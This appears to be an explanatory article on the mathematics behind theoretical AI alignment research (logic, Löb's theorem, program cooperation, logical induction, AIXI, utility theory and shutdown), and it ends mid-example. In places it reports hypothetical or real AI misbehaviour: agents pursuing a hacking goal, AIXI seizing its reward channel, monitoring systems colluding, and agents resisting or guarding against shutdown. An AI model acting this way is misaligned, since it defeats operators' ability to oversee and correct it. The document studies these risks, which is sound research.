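# The mathematics behind theoretical AI alignment research, and how people learn it

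## What theoretical alignment research is and the mathematics it shares

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. This includes their goals as well as their behavior, but scientists still know little about what goals, if any, current systems have. Much of the field therefore works with a narrower definition, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) gives as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses an older, more demanding definition, under which a smarter-than-human system is aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The paper also calls for a formal understanding of why anyone should be confident that it does.

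Theoretical alignment research uses definitions and theorems. Researchers set up a simplified model of an agent, a learner or an overseer, and work out what must hold in that model. Much other alignment research is experimental, with researchers training a system, testing it and adjusting the training.

### Why some researchers want theorems

One reason is that the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. The field of agent foundations uses mathematics and philosophy to study idealised reasoning and goal-directed systems. An essay by a researcher in the field, *Agent foundations*, argues that nobody can run experiments on agents powerful enough to be fatally dangerous, and that nobody should build one in order to try. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models,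 after another AI agent, not a human, had supplied the goal. Researchers can therefore study some kinds of dangerous agents now, which narrows the argument. They still cannot experiment on a system well beyond human ability, and the case for theory has to rest on that.

Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often come before theory, but argue that certain theoretical insights should come first where mistakes can kill people. They point to computer chess, where somebody had to define checkmate and describe the game as a tree of positions to search before anyone could design a practical program. No machine can build the full tree, so the description was useless as a program, but it gave programmers the concepts they needed to judge their shortcuts. Without those concepts, Edgar Allan Poe wrongly concluded in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily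 from the position on the board. With neural networks, application has come before theory. Classical bounds explain good predictions on new data by counting parameters, but Levine notes that they don't help explain the predictions of the very large networks engineers have already built.

The other reason is that testing before release cannot anticipate every future failure, a limit that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also records. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, with alignment research, which has to show what nobody can make the system do, including under conditions absent from the evaluation. If a system fails once in a million requests, a test of 100,000 requests will turn up no failures about 90% of the time, yet a hundred million requests from the public will produce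 about a hundred. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes the problem of detecting risks too rare to observe directly. Attackers make failures more likely by searching for them. Casper and colleagues cite a competition whose participants found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use.

Casper and colleagues judge that current methods cannot give strong quantitative assurances about how frontier systems, the most capable of the day, will behave. Theorems may not fill this gap, because a theorem holds for a mathematical model, and somebody still has to check that the model resembles the real system. Some theorists have therefore adopted more modest aims. *My research agenda in agent foundations* disclaims any aim of provably safe AI and uses proofs to understand how systems behave. UK AISI's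 *Computational Complexity Theory* still seeks formal guarantees, but together with empirical observations.

### Three uses of mathematics and ten strands of work

Theoretical alignment researchers use mathematics to state vague concerns precisely, to prove that something is possible or impossible, and to derive quantities they can measure in real systems. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), for example, addresses the concern that training on a few stand-ins for human wishes will not carry over to the rest. Its framework, Aligned-PAC learning, restates this concern as the question of how many stand-ins a learner must observe to do well on the whole family of them. Even a learner that does well on the whole family may not do what people want, because the family itself may misrepresent their wishes.

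On impossibility, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can always decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. Such results rule out a general procedure, but narrower systems may still be checkable. Work on measurement includes the learning coefficient, the exponent that describes how fast the volume of near-optimal network settings shrinks as the allowed error shrinks. Researchers estimate it by sampling settings close to those that training reached. Levine cautions that the theory behind it is exact for an idealised Bayesian learner but not for the procedure engineers actually use.

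The work divides into strands, each with its own question and its own preferred mathematics.

| Strand | Central question | Main mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | How should an idealised reasoner reason about itself, about other programs and about statements it has not yet proved? | Logic, computability |
| Power-seeking and shutdown | Which preferences give an agent reason to gather resources or resist shutdown? | Utility theory, Markov decision processes |
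| Incentive analysis | What does a given set-up reward an agent for doing, alone or among other agents? | Causal graphs, game theory |
| Infra-Bayesianism | How can an agent learn and act well when none of its hypotheses matches the true environment? | Measure theory, convexity, learning theory |
| Abstraction | When do different minds describe the world in concepts that translate into one another? | Information theory |
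| Interpretability | How does a trained network represent concepts, and how can people read them? | Linear algebra, high-dimensional geometry |
| Singular learning theory | Of the many settings that fit the data, which does learning favour? | Algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics |
| Deep learning theory | How do a network's size, starting point and training procedure shape its behaviour on new inputs? | Kernel limits, random matrices, statistical mechanics |
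| Scalable oversight | When can a weaker judge supervise a system that is better at the task? | Complexity theory, cryptography |
| Compositional and formal verification | How do guarantees about parts combine into a guarantee about the whole, and how can software check the proof? | Category theory, type theory, proof assistants |

These areas overlap. Game theory, for instance, appears in both agent foundations and incentive analysis. In incentive analysis, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks for mechanisms that steer strategic AI agents towards desirable equilibria. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

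The specialisms share a set of ideas, and courses for newcomers in 2026 list most of them as prerequisites. Reading the papers requires fluency with examples of the size given below and the ability to recognise the same operations in symbols. Extending the work in them also requires some mathematical maturity, which is the ability to read and write proofs, judge definitions and learn new mathematics unaided.

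### Probability and information

A probability distribution assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers sum to 1. The expectation of a quantity is its average, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if a failure causes a loss of 1,000 and has probability 1 in 500, the expected loss is 2. Expectations hide extremes, which matters because alignment researchers often care more about the worst case than the average.

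Bayes's rule tells a reasoner how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where the bar means "given". Suppose 1% of an AI agent's actions are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The probability that a flagged action is harmful is (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or about 15%. A monitor that sounds accurate gives mostly false alarms, because harmless actions so outnumber harmful ones.

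The denominator, P(E), becomes hard to compute in larger problems because a reasoner must add up a term for every hypothesis, and a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has more than 10³⁰ possible states. Levine gives this difficulty as a reason why models of bounded reasoners replace exact Bayesian updating with an approximation. A newcomer can read many of the papers knowing only finite sums like the ones above, but new results often need distributions over continuous or infinite spaces, which require some measure theory.

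Information theory starts with a measure of surprise. If an observer gives an outcome probability p(x), their surprise at seeing it is −log p(x), which is large for outcomes they thought unlikely. Entropy is expected surprise, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has entropy 0.693 nats, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.325, since its results are easier to guess. UK AISI treats entropy as the model of a successful formalisation, because defining this intuitive idea made a whole field tractable, and hopes that ideas in AI security can be formalised in the same way.

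KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average extra surprise from predicting with one distribution when the data come from another:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ).

If a coin is fair, p = (0.5, 0.5), and an observer believes q = (0.9, 0.1), then the KL divergence is KL(p||q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats per toss. If instead the coin follows q and the observer thinks it is fair, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the distributions agree, but it is not a distance, because the two directions can give different values. It is infinite when q gives probability zero to something that happens with positive probability under p.

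Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the average reduction in one quantity's entropy from learning the other. If a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a sensor reports it correctly 90% of the time, the observer's entropy is 0.693 nats before the reading and 0.325 after it, so the mutual information is 0.368 nats. This matches the 0.37 in the previous paragraph because mutual information is also the average KL divergence of the updated belief from the original one.

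These quantities also appear in machine learning. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Training lowers the average surprise of human writing under the model. As Levine explains, that average equals the entropy of human writing plus the KL divergence of the model from the true distribution. Since the model cannot affect the entropy, training lowers the average by lowering the KL divergence.

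### Linear algebra and neural networks

A vector is a list of numbers, such as (3, 1), that can be pictured as an arrow or a point in space. The inner product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so (3, 1) · (1, 2) = 5. When the inner product is zero, the vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers that turns one vector into another by taking the inner product of each row with the input. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Vectors that a matrix only stretches or shrinks are its eigenvectors, and the stretching factors, here 3 and 1, are its eigenvalues. Eigenvectors and eigenvalues recur throughout the theory of training, where they show the directions in which error changes quickly or slowly. Extending this material, as opposed to reading it, requires proofs about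 how eigenvalues behave as matrices grow too large to inspect.

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix, adds another vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers in the matrices and added vectors are called weights, and a large network may have trillions of them. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed once it ends. The values that flow through the layers are called activations, and they change with every input.

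Training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small repeated steps. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. The update is written w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the step size.

A network with two weights can show both how the procedure works and why it troubles alignment researchers. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ = 1 when the coin in a video game lies ahead and x₂ = 1 when the right-hand end of the level lies ahead. Suppose the coin always sits at the right-hand end, so every training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1, and the desired output is 1, meaning "go". The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Starting from (0, 0) with η = 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.2, 0.2) and reduces the loss from 1 to 0.36. The second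 moves them to (0.32, 0.32) and reduces the loss to 0.13. The weights eventually converge to (0.5, 0.5).

But every pair of weights that sums to 1 has zero loss. The pair (1, 0) implements "go to the coin" and (0, 1) implements "go right". New test levels cannot distinguish them if the coin is in its usual place, but they disagree when the coin is moved. Levine describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a trained game-playing agent had learned the equivalent of "go right". UK AISI's *Learning Theory* gives the general version of this failure, in which a model does well on its training loss but acts unsafely in a different setting, as a reason to study how training selects among solutions. The selection is easy to explain in the two-weight case, because both weights receive the same gradient at every step, but nobody has an equally good explanation for the networks in use.

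### Agents

The strands that study agents use a different vocabulary, which applies whether or not the agent is a neural network. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the world changes in response. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. Observations usually reveal only part of the world's state, so the agent holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states, and updates it by Bayes's rule or a method that needs less computation. The standard formal model of this process is the partially observable Markov decision process. Many models add a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number representing the agent's preferences, and assume that the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

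Levine uses a pizza-delivery drone to show that safety depends on beliefs as much as on goals. In a version with invented numbers, the drone starts with even odds that a lawn or a road lies below, and its camera is right 90% of the time. Landing on the lawn is worth 1, landing on the road −100, and hovering 0. After one image that shows a lawn, the drone's belief in "lawn" is 0.9 and the expected utility of landing is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so it should hover. After two such images, the odds of a lawn are 81 to 1, but the expected utility of landing is still slightly negative. After three, the odds are 729 to 1 and the expected utility is about 0.86, so the drone should land.

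Each update in that calculation assumes the camera's errors are independent. If fog causes all of them, three images carry no more information than one, and the true expectation is still −9.1. A drone that reasons correctly from its model of the world will then put the pizza down in traffic.

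## Logic and computability in agent foundations

Unlike the delivery drone, which has to model a lawn and a road, some agents may have to model programs, including rivals, copies of themselves and successors they help to write. Agent foundations takes most of its theorems about such reasoning from logic and computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute.

### Diagonalization and the halting problem

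No tool can take any program and any input and always report correctly whether the program stops or runs forever. Suppose a programmer had such a tool, H. She could then write a program D that takes a program p, uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own source code, and does the opposite. If H reports that p stops, D loops forever, and if H reports that p runs forever, D stops. Now suppose she gives D its own source code. If D stops, H must have reported that it runs forever, and if D runs forever, H must have reported that it stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

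Alan Turing published a version of this result in 1936. Mathematicians call the method diagonalization because, in a table with programs as rows and inputs as columns, D differs from each program's row at the diagonal entry, where that program runs on its own code. Rice's theorem extends the conclusion to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. Particular cases can still be easy, such as a program whose only line prints "hello".

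### Gödel coding and Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. Its sentences are only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to express facts about proofs in it by giving every formula and every proof a code number. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "m is the code of a proof of the sentence with code n" is a relation between numbers that PA can express. Logicians write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a PA proof of φ", and call □ the provability predicate. They write PA ⊢ φ for the claim, made from outside the system, that PA proves φ.

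Coding also lets sentences refer to themselves. The diagonal lemma states that for any property F expressible in arithmetic, there is a sentence ψ such that PA ⊢ ψ ↔ F(ψ), where F applies to ψ's code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves it with a function e that takes the code of a formula with one blank and returns the code of the sentence made by filling the blank with the formula's own code. Let β(n) be F(e(n)), and let ψ be the sentence made by filling β's blank with β's own code. Then ψ is F(e(β)), and e(β) is the code of ψ.

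Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns a system's trust in its own proofs:

If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

People who trust PA believe "if PA proves P, then P is true" for every P, but a sound system can prove such a statement about itself only for sentences it already proves. Critch uses the Riemann hypothesis as an example. Suppose it is false and nobody knows. If PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, it is true", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is false.

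The proof needs the diagonal lemma and three facts about □, the derivability conditions:

- Necessitation: if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- Distribution: PA ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- Introspection: PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Assume that PA ⊢ □P → P. By the diagonal lemma, choose ψ so that PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → P). PA then proves each of these lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → P), which is half of the equivalence that defines ψ.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)), by necessitation.
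3. □ψ → □(□ψ → P), by distribution.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P), by distribution again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by introspection.
6. □ψ → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → P, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. ψ, because line 7 is the other side of the equivalence that defines ψ.
9. □ψ, by necessitation.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

If P is a contradiction, □P → P means that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem then becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that if PA proves its own consistency, PA is inconsistent.

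### Cooperation between programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With Critch's payoffs, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. In open-source game theory, the players are programs, and each reads the other's source code before it acts.

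The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if and only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither owner gains by switching to another program, because the other owner's CliqueBot would then defect. But CliqueBot also defects against a copy of itself with one extra comment.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a PA proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if one exists, and otherwise defects. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so no opponent can exploit it.

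Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each appears to wait for the other to move first. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he saw face the question of what they would do, himself included, first answered it wrongly. For two versions of FairBot, perhaps written in different programming languages, let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". From the source code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part, so PA also proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds this proof that the other cooperates, so it cooperates too.

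FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot, which adds a second test. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when a proof search fails, and PA cannot prove that the search fails without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

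### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem creates a difficulty for an agent that wants to build a successor. Suppose the agent takes an action only after PA proves it safe, and its proposed successor follows the same rule. The successor will meet situations the agent cannot foresee, so the agent wants a general argument for approving it. The agent knows that the successor will take an action a only if □safe(a). To conclude that the action will be safe, the agent needs □safe(a) → safe(a). By Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication only for actions PA already proves safe. The agent would have to do the successor's reasoning in advance, which defeats the purpose of building one.

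One way out is for the agent to reason in a stronger system, with added axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses PA, but that successor has to give its own successor a still weaker system, so each generation loses some reasoning power. Researchers use the term "tiling agents" for designs that avoid this loss, because the same design can repeat indefinitely.

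The obstacle applies to agents that require proof, and no AI system in use chooses its actions by finding proofs in PA. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a forum post about a paper on the problem, defends the use of first-order logic (the logic PA uses) because it has ready-made tools for studying reflection. The post concedes that such logic fits most real environments badly, and that probabilistic and resource-bounded versions are missing. The obstacle may therefore point to a real problem of self-trust without showing what form it takes in a system that weighs evidence.

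### Reasoners with a limited budget

The original FairBot may search forever, so nobody could run it. Critch replaces it with a version that searches only proofs of fewer than k symbols, and defects if it finds none. The notation □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of fewer than k symbols". The length added by each line of the Löb argument now matters, because the final proof must stay within this limit.

Critch's parametric bounded Löb theorem covers a family of sentences p(k) and a search budget f(k). The 2016 version requires f to be computable and to grow faster than a certain lower bound. If the proof system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof within the budget f(k), then the system proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. Two bounded FairBots therefore cooperate once their budgets are large enough. The result extends to pairs of differently written programs, as long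 as each cooperates whenever it can prove within its budget that the other does.

In 2026 Levine used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to audit a collection of open problems. The model found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem and proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July. Levine calls the required condition "internal domination", which presumably means that the proof system itself can prove that the budget outgrows the bound.

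A small example shows why it is not enough for the budget to grow fast in fact. Let g be a budget that grows fast enough, and let p(k) be "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most k symbols". Define f(k) to be g(k) if p(k) is true and 0 otherwise. If PA is consistent, f and g are always equal. PA can prove the theorem's hypothesis by cases. If p(k) is false, the budget is zero, no proof fits it, and the implication holds trivially. If p(k) is true, the implication holds because its conclusion does. By the 2016 theorem, PA would then prove p(k) for every large k, and hence its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out. Internal domination excludes this f, because PA cannot prove that f, defined in this way, keeps growing.

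According to Levine, researchers have since used a purpose-built proof calculus to prove a version of the theorem in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. He cites *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a workshop paper that covers nine programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses PA with two added symbols for the actions. AI agents wrote most of its development of about 159,000 lines, but Lean's kernel checks every theorem, so readers need not trust the agents.

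*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) left open what happens when a bounded FairBot plays CupodBot, and a symmetry between the two programs settles it. FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" therefore turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. By the Löbian argument, two CupodBots with large budgets then defect against each other, even though CupodBot's rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. When FairBot plays a CupodBot with the same budget, the symmetry means that their proof searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though FairBot had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible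 if the proof system is sound. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

These results don't establish how large k must be in practice. Levine lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a proof of □P → P with k symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the existence result into a usable budget. A separate difficulty is that proving a search fails can require a larger budget than the search itself, as Duclaux and colleagues show by diagonalization. Their AntiBot searches, within budget k, for a proof that it defects against itself, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A successful search would make the proved statement false, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. If a proof of that failure always fit within the same budget, AntiBot could prove that it defects and the search would succeed,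 which is a contradiction. Several matchups depend on whether PA can prove, in about n symbols, that it has no contradiction of length n, and Duclaux and colleagues know of no answer.

Cooperation between programs may also be bad for people, for instance when one AI system monitors another and the two collude. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs and varied their transparency, meaning how much each learned about its opponent, from 0 to 1. At one setting of the programs' caution, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. This sharp threshold depends on an assumption about the open proof-length question. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still arises at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

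### Logical induction

FairBot's choice depends only on whether it finds a proof, but a practical reasoner also needs degrees of confidence in statements it has not yet proved, such as "this opponent will cooperate". Ordinary probability theory is little help, because it gives every logical truth probability 1 from the start.

Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016. It treats each logical sentence as a stock. As Levine describes it, a logical inductor sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day, while a slow deductive process reveals more theorems. A trader is an efficient (polynomial-time) strategy for buying and selling the stocks. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit.

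Suppose a short argument shows that a slow program always outputs 0. Let φₙ be "the program outputs 0 on input n", and suppose the market keeps pricing these sentences at 0.5. A trader that recognizes the pattern can buy one share at 0.5, wait until the deductive process proves the sentence, collect 1, and buy the next. It never risks more than 0.5, and its profit grows without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price such sentences near 1 before the program has finished running. For sentences with no pattern that an efficient trader can exploit, such as claims that some very distant digit of π is a 7, a price near 0.1 would be reasonable.

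The criterion prohibits only unbounded profit, so prices may be badly wrong for an arbitrarily long finite time, and it sets no deadline for them to become good. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion by considering more and more traders and setting prices that none of them can exploit forever. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use. Its existence proves that there is a coherent standard for reasoning under logical uncertainty, but leaves open whether any efficient reasoner comes close to meeting it.

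### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Logical induction deals with uncertainty about mathematics. Solomonoff induction, from 1964, deals with uncertainty about the world, and its hypotheses are all the programs that might be generating the data. A program of length L bits gets weight 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more. The probability of seeing a string of bits x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

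where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. (The coding has to prevent double counting, so that the total stays at or below 1.) To predict the next bit, the reasoner compares M(x0) with M(x1).

The main guarantee has a short proof when the data are not random. Suppose a program of 100 bits generates the true sequence. That program contributes 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to M(x) however long x becomes, so M(x) never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The predictor's total surprise, measured in bits, is at most −log₂ M(x), so it never exceeds 100. Each time the predictor gives the correct bit a probability below one half, it adds more than one bit of surprise, so it makes fewer than 100 such mistakes over an infinite sequence. Similar bounds hold when the sequence is random but follows a computable distribution.

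No program can compute this predictor. If one could, another program could run it at every step and output whichever bit it gave the lower probability. The resulting sequence would be computable, so the guarantee would limit the predictor to finitely many mistakes, yet the predictor would give the actual next bit a probability of at most 1/2 at every step. This is the diagonal argument again. A computer can approximate M from below by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close the approximation is, because a program that has produced nothing so far may produce x later.

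Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. On each turn it receives an observation and a reward, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under a Solomonoff-style mixture of environments. By construction, AIXI gets the highest possible average score across all computable environments when simpler ones are weighted more. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it is uncomputable. Its guarantee is weaker than the predictor's because actions can be irreversible. If the left door is fatal in one world and the right door is fatal in another, no agent that must choose before seeing any evidence can do well in both.

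Soares and Fallenstein raise two further problems. The first is that AIXI stands outside its environment, connected only by its inputs and outputs, whereas a real agent is a physical part of the world it models. AIXI cannot represent a world containing an exact copy of itself, because it is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable. The second is that AIXI's reward depends on its inputs, so an agent that scores well is likely to seize control of its observation channel instead of doing what its designers wanted. Soares and Fallenstein ask what problem would replace Solomonoff's for an agent computed by its environment, and call this naturalized induction.

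### Intractable questions and undefined ones

Critics can object that these models rely on an impossible step to do the hardest part. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, notes that proving what an arbitrary program does is very hard, and considers simulation instead. Its example program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs play each other with ε = 0.05, the simulations nest 20 levels deep on average before one program cooperates outright, and the program at each level above then copies that move. This method can still take a long time to run.

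However, FairBot only has to prove things about programs that people have written to be understood, and it defects against the rest. Bounded proof search works less well for neural networks, because their weights offer no obvious route to short proofs. Duclaux and colleagues judge proof search impractical even for their own small programs, and they work out what the programs would do without running them. The intractability objection is therefore strongest against proposals to build proof-searching agents and weak against impossibility results such as the Löbian obstacle, which would hold even if the searches took no computation.

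Another objection is that some of the questions have no agreed meaning. A counterlogical is a question about what would follow if a logical falsehood were true, for example if a program that returns "cooperate" on some input returned "defect". In standard logic a false premise implies everything, so "if the program defected, it would earn a million" and "if it defected, it would earn nothing" are both true.

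Löb's theorem can lead an agent that relies on proofs to make a bad choice. Suppose an agent can take 5 dollars or 10, and follows the rule "take the 5 if PA proves P, otherwise take the 10", where P is "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If PA proves P, the agent takes the 5, which makes the first half of P true, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent doesn't take the 10. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □P → P, where □P means "PA proves P". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, and the agent takes the 5. Functional decision theory, a proposal in which an agent evaluates the possible outputs of its own decision procedure, needs a better account of such conditionals, and no proposed account is generally accepted.

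### How much logic a newcomer needs

A newcomer needs roughly the middle third of a first logic course to read these papers: formal proofs, soundness and completeness, the halting problem, Gödel coding, the diagonal lemma and the incompleteness theorems. Anyone who can reproduce the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem and explain why □P and P differ can follow most of the arguments about FairBot. Logical induction also requires some probability and a clear understanding of polynomial time.

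Extending this work requires material that a first logic course often omits. Barasz and colleagues use provability logic, whose fixed-point theorems let a computer work out how programs like FairBot act against each other. The open questions about budgets belong to proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be. Much of the rest of a logic course, including the model theory of algebraic structures, infinite cardinals and the independence results of set theory, rarely appears in this work.

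## Utility theory and Markov decision processes in work on power-seeking and shutdown

The players in the Prisoner's Dilemma had numerical payoffs from the start. Research on power-seeking and shutdown begins with the more basic question of when numbers can represent an agent's preferences.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. Take a finite set of outcomes, and call a probability distribution over them a lottery. Write L ≽ M if the agent weakly prefers L to M, meaning that it likes L at least as much. The theorem has four axioms:

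- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then some mixture pL + (1 − p)N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: for any N and any p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under L as under M. The function is unique up to replacing u with au + b, where a is positive. It can be constructed by assigning utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Suppose these are a gold medal and no medal. If the agent is indifferent between a silver medal and a gamble with a 70% chance of gold and a 30% chance of no medal, silver has utility 0.7. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists, and independence means that replacing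 the silver medal with the gamble inside any larger lottery leaves the agent indifferent.

The usual argument for the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent poorer for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it holds A, it will pay a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to get A back. A similar pump exploits violations of independence. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C. If it holds the toss between A and C, it will pay to swap it for the toss between B and C. If it wins B, it will pay again to swap B for A.

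Continuity is harder to defend this way, because an agent that won't accept any risk of death for a dollar doesn't suffer a sure loss. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) rejects continuity for AI agents because non-Archimedean utilities let some considerations infinitely outweigh others. It also rejects completeness.

### The dispute over coherence

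Some alignment researchers conclude from such arguments that capable agents will behave like expected-utility maximizers. Levine argues more cautiously that competition may select for such agents, because agents with exploitable preferences lose resources. But the theorem assumes the axioms and does not show that violating them leads to losses, so that claim has to rest on money-pump arguments.

Money-pump arguments give little support for completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between X and Y, or between X and Y+, but prefers Y+ to Y. If it starts with Y+, it might swap to X and then to Y, ending with something worse than it had. Thornley (2025) replies in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, for example by never accepting an option worse than one it has given up. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a forum post, proves that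 agents following such a rule avoid every money pump that their own preferences would force them into.

Some philosophers answer that it is irrational to let past options affect a present choice. Thornley considers this irrelevant to engineering, where it only matters whether an agent can choose this way. The comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* raise a more practical worry. An agent that sticks to a plan might settle on one in which nobody presses its shutdown button, and then stop its operators from pressing it.

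The theorem is also weak because outcomes can be whole histories. In that case, an agent that walks around the A-B-C cycle forever maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to every other. We therefore can't predict anything from expected-utility maximization without restricting what the agent's preferences are about.

### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding their actions, usually makes such a restriction by attaching rewards to single steps. A Markov decision process, or MDP, has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its face value. The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state. The highest achievable value,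 V\*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′. The best an agent can do is to choose the action with the best combination of immediate reward and discounted future value.

Suppose a machine is on and has two actions. Working pays 1 per step but carries a 10% chance of permanent shutdown, after which it earns nothing. Guarding its power supply while it works pays only 0.8 but removes the risk. The Bellman equation for the "on" state is

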